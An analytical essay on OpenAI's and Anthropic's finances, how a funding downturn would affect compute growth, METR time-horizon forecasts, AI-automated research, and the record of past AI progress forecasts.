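OpenAI needs outside funding much more than Anthropic does. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company expected to spend $45 billion more in 2026 than it takes in, about 80% above its earlier forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, adds that OpenAI is still trying to close a funding round that it has cut to $20 billion.

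| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Costs per dollar of revenue | $2.35 | $1.03 |
| Cash flow | $45 billion outflow expected in 2026 | $3.45 billion inflow in the first half of 2026 |
| Future compute commitments | About $750 billion | $630 billion to $800 billion |

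The Anthropic revenue figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's listing prospectus. OpenAI has become only slightly less dependent on outside funding since 2025, when it spent about $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Its audited accounts for that year, made public by the press, show an operating loss of $20.9 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors).

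OpenAI's $122 billion round from early 2026 would cover the $85 billion it expects to burn in 2026 and 2027, if investors have paid it all in. But that forecast depends on revenue tripling in 2027, from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and spending stayed as planned, OpenAI would burn $75 billion in 2027 and $120 billion over the two years, almost the whole round. However, it would spend less on serving customers if it had fewer of them, and it also had some cash before the round.

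Even if everything goes to plan, OpenAI will need more money later in the decade. In July it told investors it expected a total cash outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. The same presentation put its compute bill at $856 billion, up from a target of about $600 billion in February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The table's lower figure for commitments comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

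Anthropic could go much longer without new investors. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion in the middle of 2026, before it received the proceeds of its listing. Dina puts those proceeds at more than $100 billion, while CBS News reported $81.3 billion. With either figure, the company has around $200 billion, and it roughly covers its costs.

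Anthropic's weakness is in its contracts. Tully counts $630 billion of agreements for compute, and Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. Its customers can mostly leave at any time. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and in June they had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That is less than 3% of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers.

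Revenue depends on prices as much as on the number of customers. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If competition had halved its prices without increasing usage, revenue would have been $5.8 billion, leaving about $200 million after compute for staff and other costs.

### What happens to experiments

One might expect a laboratory short of money to cut research first, because serving customers brings in revenue immediately and experiments do not. Research also uses most of the compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for developing future models and $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to Kahn, so about 80% of the total went to research and development.

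Long contracts for chips protect AI experiments from a funding downturn for a while. Suppose a laboratory rents 100,000 chips that it cannot give back and uses 80,000 for research and 20,000 for customers. If customer demand halves, 10,000 chips fall idle. The laboratory still has to pay for them, so it may as well use them for research. Research would then have 90,000 chips even though revenue had halved.

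A laboratory can maintain its research compute only as long as it can pay for it. Once its cash runs out, it must renegotiate, find a buyer or go bankrupt, and its research compute could then fall suddenly. A forecaster tracking only the number of experiments would get no warning. The ratio of cash to fixed payments due over the next two years would be a much better indicator.

Some contracts can end early. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for a data centre in Memphis under a deal that runs to May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice. Short notice helps a laboratory that needs to save money, but it also lets the supplier drop the laboratory for a better customer.

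### Cloud companies and lenders

When a laboratory spends less on computing, its cloud provider earns less. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, and *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* (Ehsan, 2026) calls it both "partner and landlord". A failure at OpenAI would therefore hurt Microsoft as both a supplier and a shareholder, though Microsoft could rent the same machines to others and has large profits from other products.

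Cloud companies can stop ordering chips within months, but the amount of compute in use keeps rising as earlier orders arrive. A company that runs 100,000 chips and has 50,000 more on the way will still grow its computing capacity by half after it stops ordering. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its economic effects, thinks a cut in capital spending might take a couple of years to slow AI. By then, further advances might have attracted new investment.

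Lenders can act faster on projects that have not started. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to borrow to pay for growth, and OpenAI's borrowing is expensive because it has no credit rating from the major agencies. Anthropic has also begun to buy chips for some data centres instead of only renting them. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, so buying them will make the company more dependent on large sums up front. Until now it has spent little on equipment, spending $482 million in the first half of 2026.

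Lenders often accept chips as collateral, which they can take if the borrower fails to pay. An interviewee in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls that "just crazy" because chips lose value quickly, while admitting that they earn revenue. The same interviewee says that Nvidia guarantees large debts for OpenAI's data centres and that OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips in return.

Under these arrangements, a fall in the price of compute could reduce lending. If rental prices drop, the chips are worth less as collateral, and lenders ask for more security or refuse the next loan. A guarantee from Nvidia only moves the risk, because Nvidia's own income depends on the same customers. The banks that could not sell on an Nvidia-backed loan in December may have already concluded this.

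### Staff and the move to larger companies

Researchers may leave a laboratory before it runs short of money, because shares make up part of their pay. For example, if a researcher receives $300,000 in salary and $700,000 in shares each year, a halving of the share price cuts her yearly pay from $1 million to $650,000. Her employer can then issue her more shares, pay her more cash when cash is scarce, or risk losing her.

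The best long-run evidence on where inventors go when funding falls comes from the Great Depression. In the 1920s, independent inventors, who worked outside companies, received around 70% of US patents. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2023) uses more than a century of patents to compare counties where many banks had suspended business with less affected counties in the same state. Patenting by independent inventors fell 13% more in the harder-hit counties, and the gap lasted for 70 years.

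Large companies in those counties patented more, with the greatest increase among young and inexperienced inventors, whose independent work had fallen most. Babina and colleagues infer that companies hired people who could no longer afford to invent alone. The patents that disappeared were mostly of lower quality, so counting patents overstates the loss to technology.

Losing access to money seems to have mattered more than the general slump. The results were similar with other measures of local financial trouble, but not with falling shop sales or unemployment. But banks rarely lent to inventors directly, so bank closures are only a proxy for the loss of local investors.

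Scarce finance also hurt companies' own research. *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, by Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas, links bank distress to fewer patents by private firms. Technology still advanced overall because enough research-intensive companies were in counties with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital.

Google, Microsoft and other companies that can fund AI from existing profits are a modern equivalent of the first of those two protections. If start-ups fail, many of their researchers will probably move to these companies. The second protection does not apply, because frontier AI needs more capital than almost any other kind of research. The large companies are also less secure than they were, now that Meta's investment exceeds the cash its business brings in.

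### Would a bust slow AI more than the 2000 crash slowed the internet?

A reader of one of Todd's articles argued that a funding downturn would slow AI research, because AI improves through exponential growth in compute and methods, which requires exponential growth in money and in the number of people entering the field. A bust would end the growth in money and probably the growth in people. Other technologies are less sensitive to a downturn. Apple had more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and no good way to invest it, so a shortage of investors would hardly have slowed the iPhone.

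After 2000, internet traffic could keep doubling because companies had already laid far more fibre than anyone needed. AI laboratories have much less spare capacity. They use most of their compute for research, and each new generation of models has usually needed more of it than the last. If a laboratory's compute stopped growing, it would lose one of its main sources of progress.

Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment in compute would slow AI a lot, but said that shares can crash without investment falling much, especially when the cloud companies' revenue does not depend on the economic cycle. He found this less plausible than when he first wrote the article, because companies now borrow more and spend a larger share of their revenue on data centres. The reader accepted his point about compute already on the way, and now thinks it less likely that lower investment and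 slower progress would keep reinforcing each other.

Laboratories' own revenue also helps protect them from a downturn. Anthropic shows that a frontier laboratory can roughly cover its costs while spending heavily on research. But this revenue depends partly on the boom, because some customers are start-ups spending their investors' money. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in the third quarter, while venture funding was falling, so this effect has not been strong so far.

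Cheaper compute would also soften a bust. The Information reported in early December that some Nvidia servers were going unsold and that rental rates were falling. If a research group's budget falls by 40% and the price of compute falls by half, the group can rent 20% more compute than before. The benefit would go mainly to universities, new start-ups and others not tied to a contract. A laboratory with a contract at the old price would keep paying it. Low prices would also discourage cloud companies from buying the next generation of chips.

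Government money would do less to offset a funding downturn, at least at the present scale. Governments spent many billions of dollars supporting venture-backed companies during the pandemic. One British package that Howell and colleagues cite was worth $300 million, which would cover OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026 for less than three days. A government could pay for much more if it regarded AI as a military necessity, but the US administration ruled out a bailout in 2025.

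If a company that released a model with freely downloadable weights went bankrupt, people could still run copies of the model, adapt it to new tasks and use it in experiments. This would preserve most of the capability already released and give researchers a cheap starting point. But training a better model would still take money, and the companies that release open-weight models need funding too.

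## Projecting capability when compute grows more slowly

A lasting fall in investment would slow the growth of the compute that laboratories use for research. To estimate how much this would slow AI progress, a forecaster needs a rule for predicting capability from compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) proposed that if compute grows half as fast, METR's time horizon also grows half as fast.

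Growth here means the number of doublings per year. If compute quadruples every year, it doubles twice a year, so halving its growth leaves it doubling once a year. The laboratories still have more chips each year.

### From compute to time horizons

The model uses four quantities:

- Y is the time horizon at 50% reliability.
- C is the compute that goes into training a model.
- E is the compute that goes into experiments on better methods.
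- A is the quality of the methods. If A doubles, a training run achieves what used to take twice the compute.

The first equation makes the time horizon depend on methods and training compute together:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be almost any smooth function. The second equation describes how methods improve:

yearly improvement in A = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Economists use the same form to model how research produces ideas, usually with researchers as the input instead of computers. λ sets how much extra compute speeds up the research, and β sets how quickly further gains get harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage improvement, k × E^λ / A^β, which shrinks as A rises unless E rises enough to offset this. If E grows steadily, A ends up growing λ/β times as fast. In one estimate for OpenAI, λ/β is about 0.95, so methods would improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows.

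If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, the two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute, A × C. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, which the model can reproduce only if γ is constant. Growth in the time horizon is then proportional to growth in compute.

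Two steady trends are weak evidence that one causes the other. The number of researchers also grew over those years and would fit about as well. The causal claim comes from the second equation, which assumes that better methods come only from experiments on computers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods ever faster without more compute.

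### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained its family's models, which come in several sizes, with much the same methods, so A hardly varies within a family. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

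Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of training compute, a single slope relating log time horizon to log compute explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which leaves the largest models short of data, and correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The slope was about 0.454, so ten times the training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

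The lines flattened a little at the top, which suggests that returns may be falling. Most time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. For Llama, the researchers ran METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. METR's original seven-month doubling time means that the time horizon grew about 3.3-fold a year. With a slope of 0.454, that growth implies that effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues attribute about 3.5-fold to algorithmic progress, which leaves roughly fourfold for extra training compute, so the two contributed about equally. But the 95% confidence interval for algorithmic progress runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year, so the split is very uncertain.

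### The delays in the 2025 forecast

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those plans, compute would grow at about its usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Their model projected a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

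The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. The slowdown hardly affects a one-week milestone reached in 2027, but a one-month milestone reached in the 2030s comes after years of slower growth.

When they allowed returns to fall, as the flattening lines suggested, the delays grew, from two years to seven for a one-week time horizon. They treat the delay in their main forecast as a lower bound if returns fall at all.

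Both dates now look late. Even at the old pace of doubling every seven months, Kinniment and colleagues' figure of 27 hours in November 2026 would reach a month by the middle of 2028. OpenAI has also increased its compute budget since then, so the forecast slowdown may come later if the company can raise the money.

### The same rule with late-2026 figures

A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes about 2.6 doublings (log2(167/27)). At METR's recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 9.5 months, putting a one-month time horizon in September 2027. If compute growth halves, the model gives 19 months, or June 2028.

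Halving the growth of compute is a smaller shock than halving spending on it. Chips stay in use after a company buys them, so a spending cut makes the stock grow more slowly without shrinking it. Suppose the industry had 50 units of compute a year ago, has bought 50 more since, and now has 100, and that the price per unit stays the same. The table shows the stock, and the wait for a one-month time horizon, under different budgets for next year.

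| Units bought next year | Stock after a year | Doublings in the year | Time from 27 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (spending doubles) | 200 | 1.00 | 9.5 months |
| 50 (spending stays level) | 150 | 0.58 | 16 months |
| 41 (compute growth halves) | 141 | 0.50 | 19 months |
| 25 (spending halves) | 125 | 0.32 | 29 months |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | Never, in this model |

Spending has to double to maintain the old pace, so growth slows even if the budget stays level. Halving the budget cuts growth to about a third of its former rate.

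The last column assumes that the stock keeps growing by the same percentage. If the industry instead buys 25 units every year, each purchase is a smaller share of a larger stock, and the step takes about 35 months. Chips also wear out or become too costly to run. If the stock has been doubling every year and chips last three years, the oldest seventh drops out next year. Buying 25 units would then raise the stock only from 100 to about 111, and at that rate the step would take more than five years. If chips last five years, only about 3 units would drop out, and the effect would be small.

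Cheaper chips partly offset a smaller budget. If a dollar buys 40% more compute next year, half the budget buys 35 units instead of 25, and the wait falls from 29 months to about 22.

Real compute has been growing faster than in the example. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November estimate that AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, halving the number of units bought would cut the stock's growth to 28% of its former rate, and the step would take about 34 months. The faster a stock has been growing, the larger the share of it that was bought recently, so a spending cut slows its growth more.

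Epoch AI also estimates that spending on compute is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If these estimates are right, the two labs are taking a growing share of the world's AI chips, paying more for them, or both. A lab cannot increase its share forever, so its compute would eventually grow more slowly even if nobody cut spending.

The stock example fits companies that own their chips. If a laboratory rents its chips, halving its spending roughly halves its compute as soon as its contracts allow. The cloud company can then rent those chips to a competitor, so one laboratory's compute can shrink while the industry's grows. A forecast about "the best AI system" depends more on the best-funded laboratory than on the average one.

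The calculation also assumes that capability responds to compute at once, but orders already placed would keep the stock of chips growing for a year or two after a spending cut, and a model takes months to train. Laboratories can also move chips from serving customers to research, but one that already uses 80% of its compute for research could increase its research compute by at most 25%, and only once. The 27-hour starting point covers only tasks with checkable answers.

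### Why METR's trend sped up

A more basic weakness of the 19-month figure is that the model's rule is based on steady growth in time horizons, but the doubling time has since fallen from about seven months to 3.6 months. If compute growth did not also speed up, something else caused the acceleration, and the rule may misjudge how much slower compute growth would delay capability.

METR investigated this at Anthropic, spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It combined many benchmark scores into an index, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, gives the speed-up as 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about benchmark difficulty gave estimates from 1.1, which would be hardly any speed-up, to 2.9.

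METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the faster progress. It guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the speedup came from AI systems doing research work. Outsiders cannot properly check either finding because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also described much of that evidence as open to several interpretations.

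Laboratories' heavy use of reinforcement learning for programming and mathematics is another likely cause of the speed-up. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures and found it in three, all concentrated in those two fields. It found none on the WeirdML test, although it had too little early data to be sure. If reinforcement learning caused much of the speed-up, part of it may be temporary, because a laboratory can raise reinforcement learning from 5% of its training compute to 50% but cannot raise that share tenfold again.

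Changes to METR's test may also account for some of the apparent acceleration, because the doubling time depends somewhat on which tasks the test includes. For the January version of the test, METR (2026) timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

The forecast depends on what caused the recent speed-up. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon doubles 3.3 times a year. METR's long-run trend accounts for about 1.9 of those doublings, and the speed-up adds about 1.5. Suppose the long-run trend depends on compute and the speed-up does not. Halving compute growth would then leave about 2.4 doublings a year, and reaching a one-month time horizon would take 13 months, compared with 19 if the whole pace halved. If the speed-up was a one-off gain that is now ending, only half of the long-run pace would remain, and it would take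 34 months.

### Whether AI can replace lost compute growth

The 13-month case assumes that AI's contribution to research would hold up if compute grew more slowly. OpenAI has published the most detail on that contribution. According to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time for one AI agent. Before June, the agents ran for fewer hours than the staff worked. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August.

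OpenAI's agents do much less of the work of deciding what to research. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results. Of the tasks the agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

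These figures measure activity and success on single tasks, which can rise much faster than research progress. OpenAI makes the same point and adds that its available compute also grew, so the agents may not account for all of the extra experiments. It calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

In August, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities and moved work on it into more secure systems. The chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by using more chips for other models. They evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if compute was limiting them.

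Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version of their model in which progress depends on researchers as well as compute. Using estimates for OpenAI, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, they found that halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth would slow it by about 90%, so the time horizon would double only once every five or six years.

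That version counts only human staff, but its formula can also give the AI labour needed to offset slower compute growth. Compute growth has about twice the weight of labour growth (1.31 against 0.64) because compute also goes into training. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, up from 1.6-fold, to keep the time horizon on its old path.

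OpenAI's agent hours grew at that rate or faster in 2026, but an hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time. Agents do some kinds of research work well and others poorly, so researchers spend more and more of their day on the work agents cannot do. The formula also assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute, which is the main point in dispute.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the Anthropic findings rule out the strongest form of the objection, that speeding up labour alone would hardly help because experiments would still have to wait for chips. Progress sped up about twofold, and Davidson says compute growth had not accelerated. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later.

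Anthropic's compute was growing very fast throughout. The evidence therefore shows that extra labour helps when compute is growing several-fold a year, but it is little guide to what extra labour would do if compute stood still. The size of the effect is also uncertain. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it accounts for about 1.7-fold, and reinforcement learning or other changes account for the rest.

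The agents would not use much of a laboratory's compute. According to OpenAI's November report, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A thousand researchers at that rate would use about $600 million a year, compared with OpenAI's total costs of $34 billion in 2025. A laboratory short of money could therefore keep its agents running and cut experiments. With fewer experiments, it would matter more to choose them well, which is the part of the work that people still do.

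### Better methods with level compute

The simple rule implies that methods would stop improving if research compute stopped growing. The second equation implies a milder slowdown for the first few years, because laboratories would still run experiments on their existing chips.

Suppose β is 1, so that a year of experiments with a given amount of compute always adds the same amount to A, and suppose A is 1 on the day compute stops growing. If methods had been improving 3.5-fold a year, A is then rising by about 1.25 a year. It reaches 2.25 after one year and 3.5 after two, so the 3.5-fold gain that used to take one year now takes two. In the third year A rises from 3.5 to 4.75, or only 36%. If training compute also stays level, the time horizon would grow about 1.4-fold in the first year after the freeze, based on the Llama and Qwen slope, compared with 3.3-fold in the year before it.

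If compute stayed level, progress would therefore slow a great deal but not stop. The slowdown could be greater if some methods work only at a scale nobody has tried. Davidson raises the possibility that such "scale-dependent algorithms" account for much of past progress, in which case laboratories could not discover the next ones without larger training runs. He counts METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against this possibility.

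### How fast AI gets cheaper

Better methods also reduce the cost of running AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

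The price of a capability falls fastest just after the capability first appears, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. If a bust drove some of those competitors out of business, prices might fall more slowly at first.

Other researchers get much lower rates because they measure different prices.

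| What the researchers measured | Source | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score | Roodman and Bye | Down 92% (13-fold) |
| List price, with capability and speed held constant | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Down 71% (3.4-fold) |
| List price, adjusted for quality | Zhu | Down about 52% (2.1-fold) |
| Price of the same model over time | Zhu | Down about 10% |
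| Price per completed task | Zhu | No fall |

The second row comes from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which used weekly prices from February 2024 to October 2026. Prices of models already on sale hardly moved. Nearly all of the fall came from new models that offered more capability for the money. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use more text per task. Zhu's quality-adjusted price trend depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the trend by two thirds, though it hardly changed the ranking of the models.

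One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so low prices partly reflect investors' subsidies. A bust would end those subsidies, but the possible effect on prices is limited. If OpenAI had to raise prices 2.35-fold to cover its third-quarter costs, the increase would undo only about four months of a 13-fold yearly fall, or more than a year of decline at Zhu's slower rate.

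The choice of price measure also affects whether agents could make up for lost compute growth. In the labour calculation above, research labour had to grow 6.7-fold a year. With a level budget for agents, a 13-fold yearly fall in price would provide more than enough growth, and a 3.4-fold fall would provide about half the required growth factor. If the price per completed task is not falling, a level budget buys no extra work. Research tasks resemble Zhu's completed tasks more than exam questions, so the 13-fold figure is probably too high. Zhu's series covers a short period, though, and ordinary commercial tasks may be a poor guide to research.

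### Forecasts of faster progress

Some forecasters expect AI research to speed up so much that slower compute growth would matter little. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, moved its forecasts earlier after reading METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

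In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they expected slower growth in training compute and staff to slow progress, before counting the effect of automated research. Their November forecast implies that automation will more than offset this. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but that assumption does not cover a shortage of money. Since chips already on order will arrive through 2027, a funding downturn that began now would probably come too late to change the forecast much.

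Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly stresses METR's finding that no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns have appeared so far. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) But studying a company whose compute spending is growing fourfold a year is unlikely to reveal the bottleneck that a funding downturn would create.

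Davidson is more cautious than the AI Futures Project. He now finds it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but he treats whether progress would then keep accelerating on its own as a separate question. With level compute, that would require each gain in AI capability to produce an equal or larger gain next, even as experiments became scarcer relative to the agents proposing them. He thinks the evidence has moved in that direction but "still could go either way". Even without this feedback loop, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. In the Whitfill model, doubling the pace would cancel out a halving of compute growth.

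## How past forecasts of continued progress or a stall turned out

Others had made dated forecasts of AI progress before the AI Futures Project. Enough forecasts have now reached their target dates to compare the mistake of expecting too much with that of announcing a stall too early.

### Contests that began in 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 52% by 2025. This surprised Steinhardt, who doubted that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. A Google model scored 50.3% within a year of the forecast.

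The forecasters also gave ranges that should have contained the result 90% of the time. *AI forecasting one year in* reported that two of the first four results fell outside them. If the ranges had been accurate and the four benchmarks independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time. A year later, Steinhardt wrote in Bounded Regret's *AI forecasting two years in* that the forecasters had done poorly and underestimated progress. In a separate Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other measures, such as computing power and research publications, according to an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy.

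A larger test began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
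|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain these misses, because the same people were too hopeful about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

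Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules across the 38 questions, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The no-change rule did well mainly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, and it would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

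### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters predicted 2025 benchmark results much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored survey forecasts from around the end of 2024.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
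| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |

Two of the four forecasts were clearly too low, one was too high and one was almost exact. The respondents' forecast of AI companies' combined revenue was further off, at about half the actual figure.

Cotra answered the same survey in December 2024. She judged in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Weeks later she made the time-horizon forecast for 2026 that proved far too low. Since her errors on capability changed direction from one year to the next, a forecaster should be wary of simply correcting for last year's bias.

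*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) set up monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. A new model almost immediately matched the panel's 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro. Individual forecasts also varied widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly double the experts' median.

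### The scoring of "AI 2027" and other optimistic forecasts

In *AI 2027* (April 2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. They chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. They included many numerical predictions so that people could check them.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in February 2026 by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with its predicted pace. On average, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

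The scenario's accuracy varied greatly by subject. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, as predicted.

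For time horizons, the grade depends on which curve counts as the prediction, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in the model the forecasters had meant to draw. The forecasters graded themselves, so outsiders should check such choices.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR's newer findings at Anthropic are right, AI is already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario expected it to five months later. Their calculation relies on METR's guess about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

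Kokotajlo and Lifland both forecast when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI tools. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's median in August was January 2030, although he used the same evidence and the same model. He also left a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

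Other prominent optimists were less accurate about dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 well-known predictions, five of which had come due by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 came true. In the four that failed, Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of radiologists' work, Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't apply to optimists in general.

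Some of these forecasts got the direction right but expected change too soon. Sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were running at over $500 million a year in September 2025 and at over $2.5 billion by April 2026, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Altman's prediction about agents was probably off by months rather than years, at least for programming.

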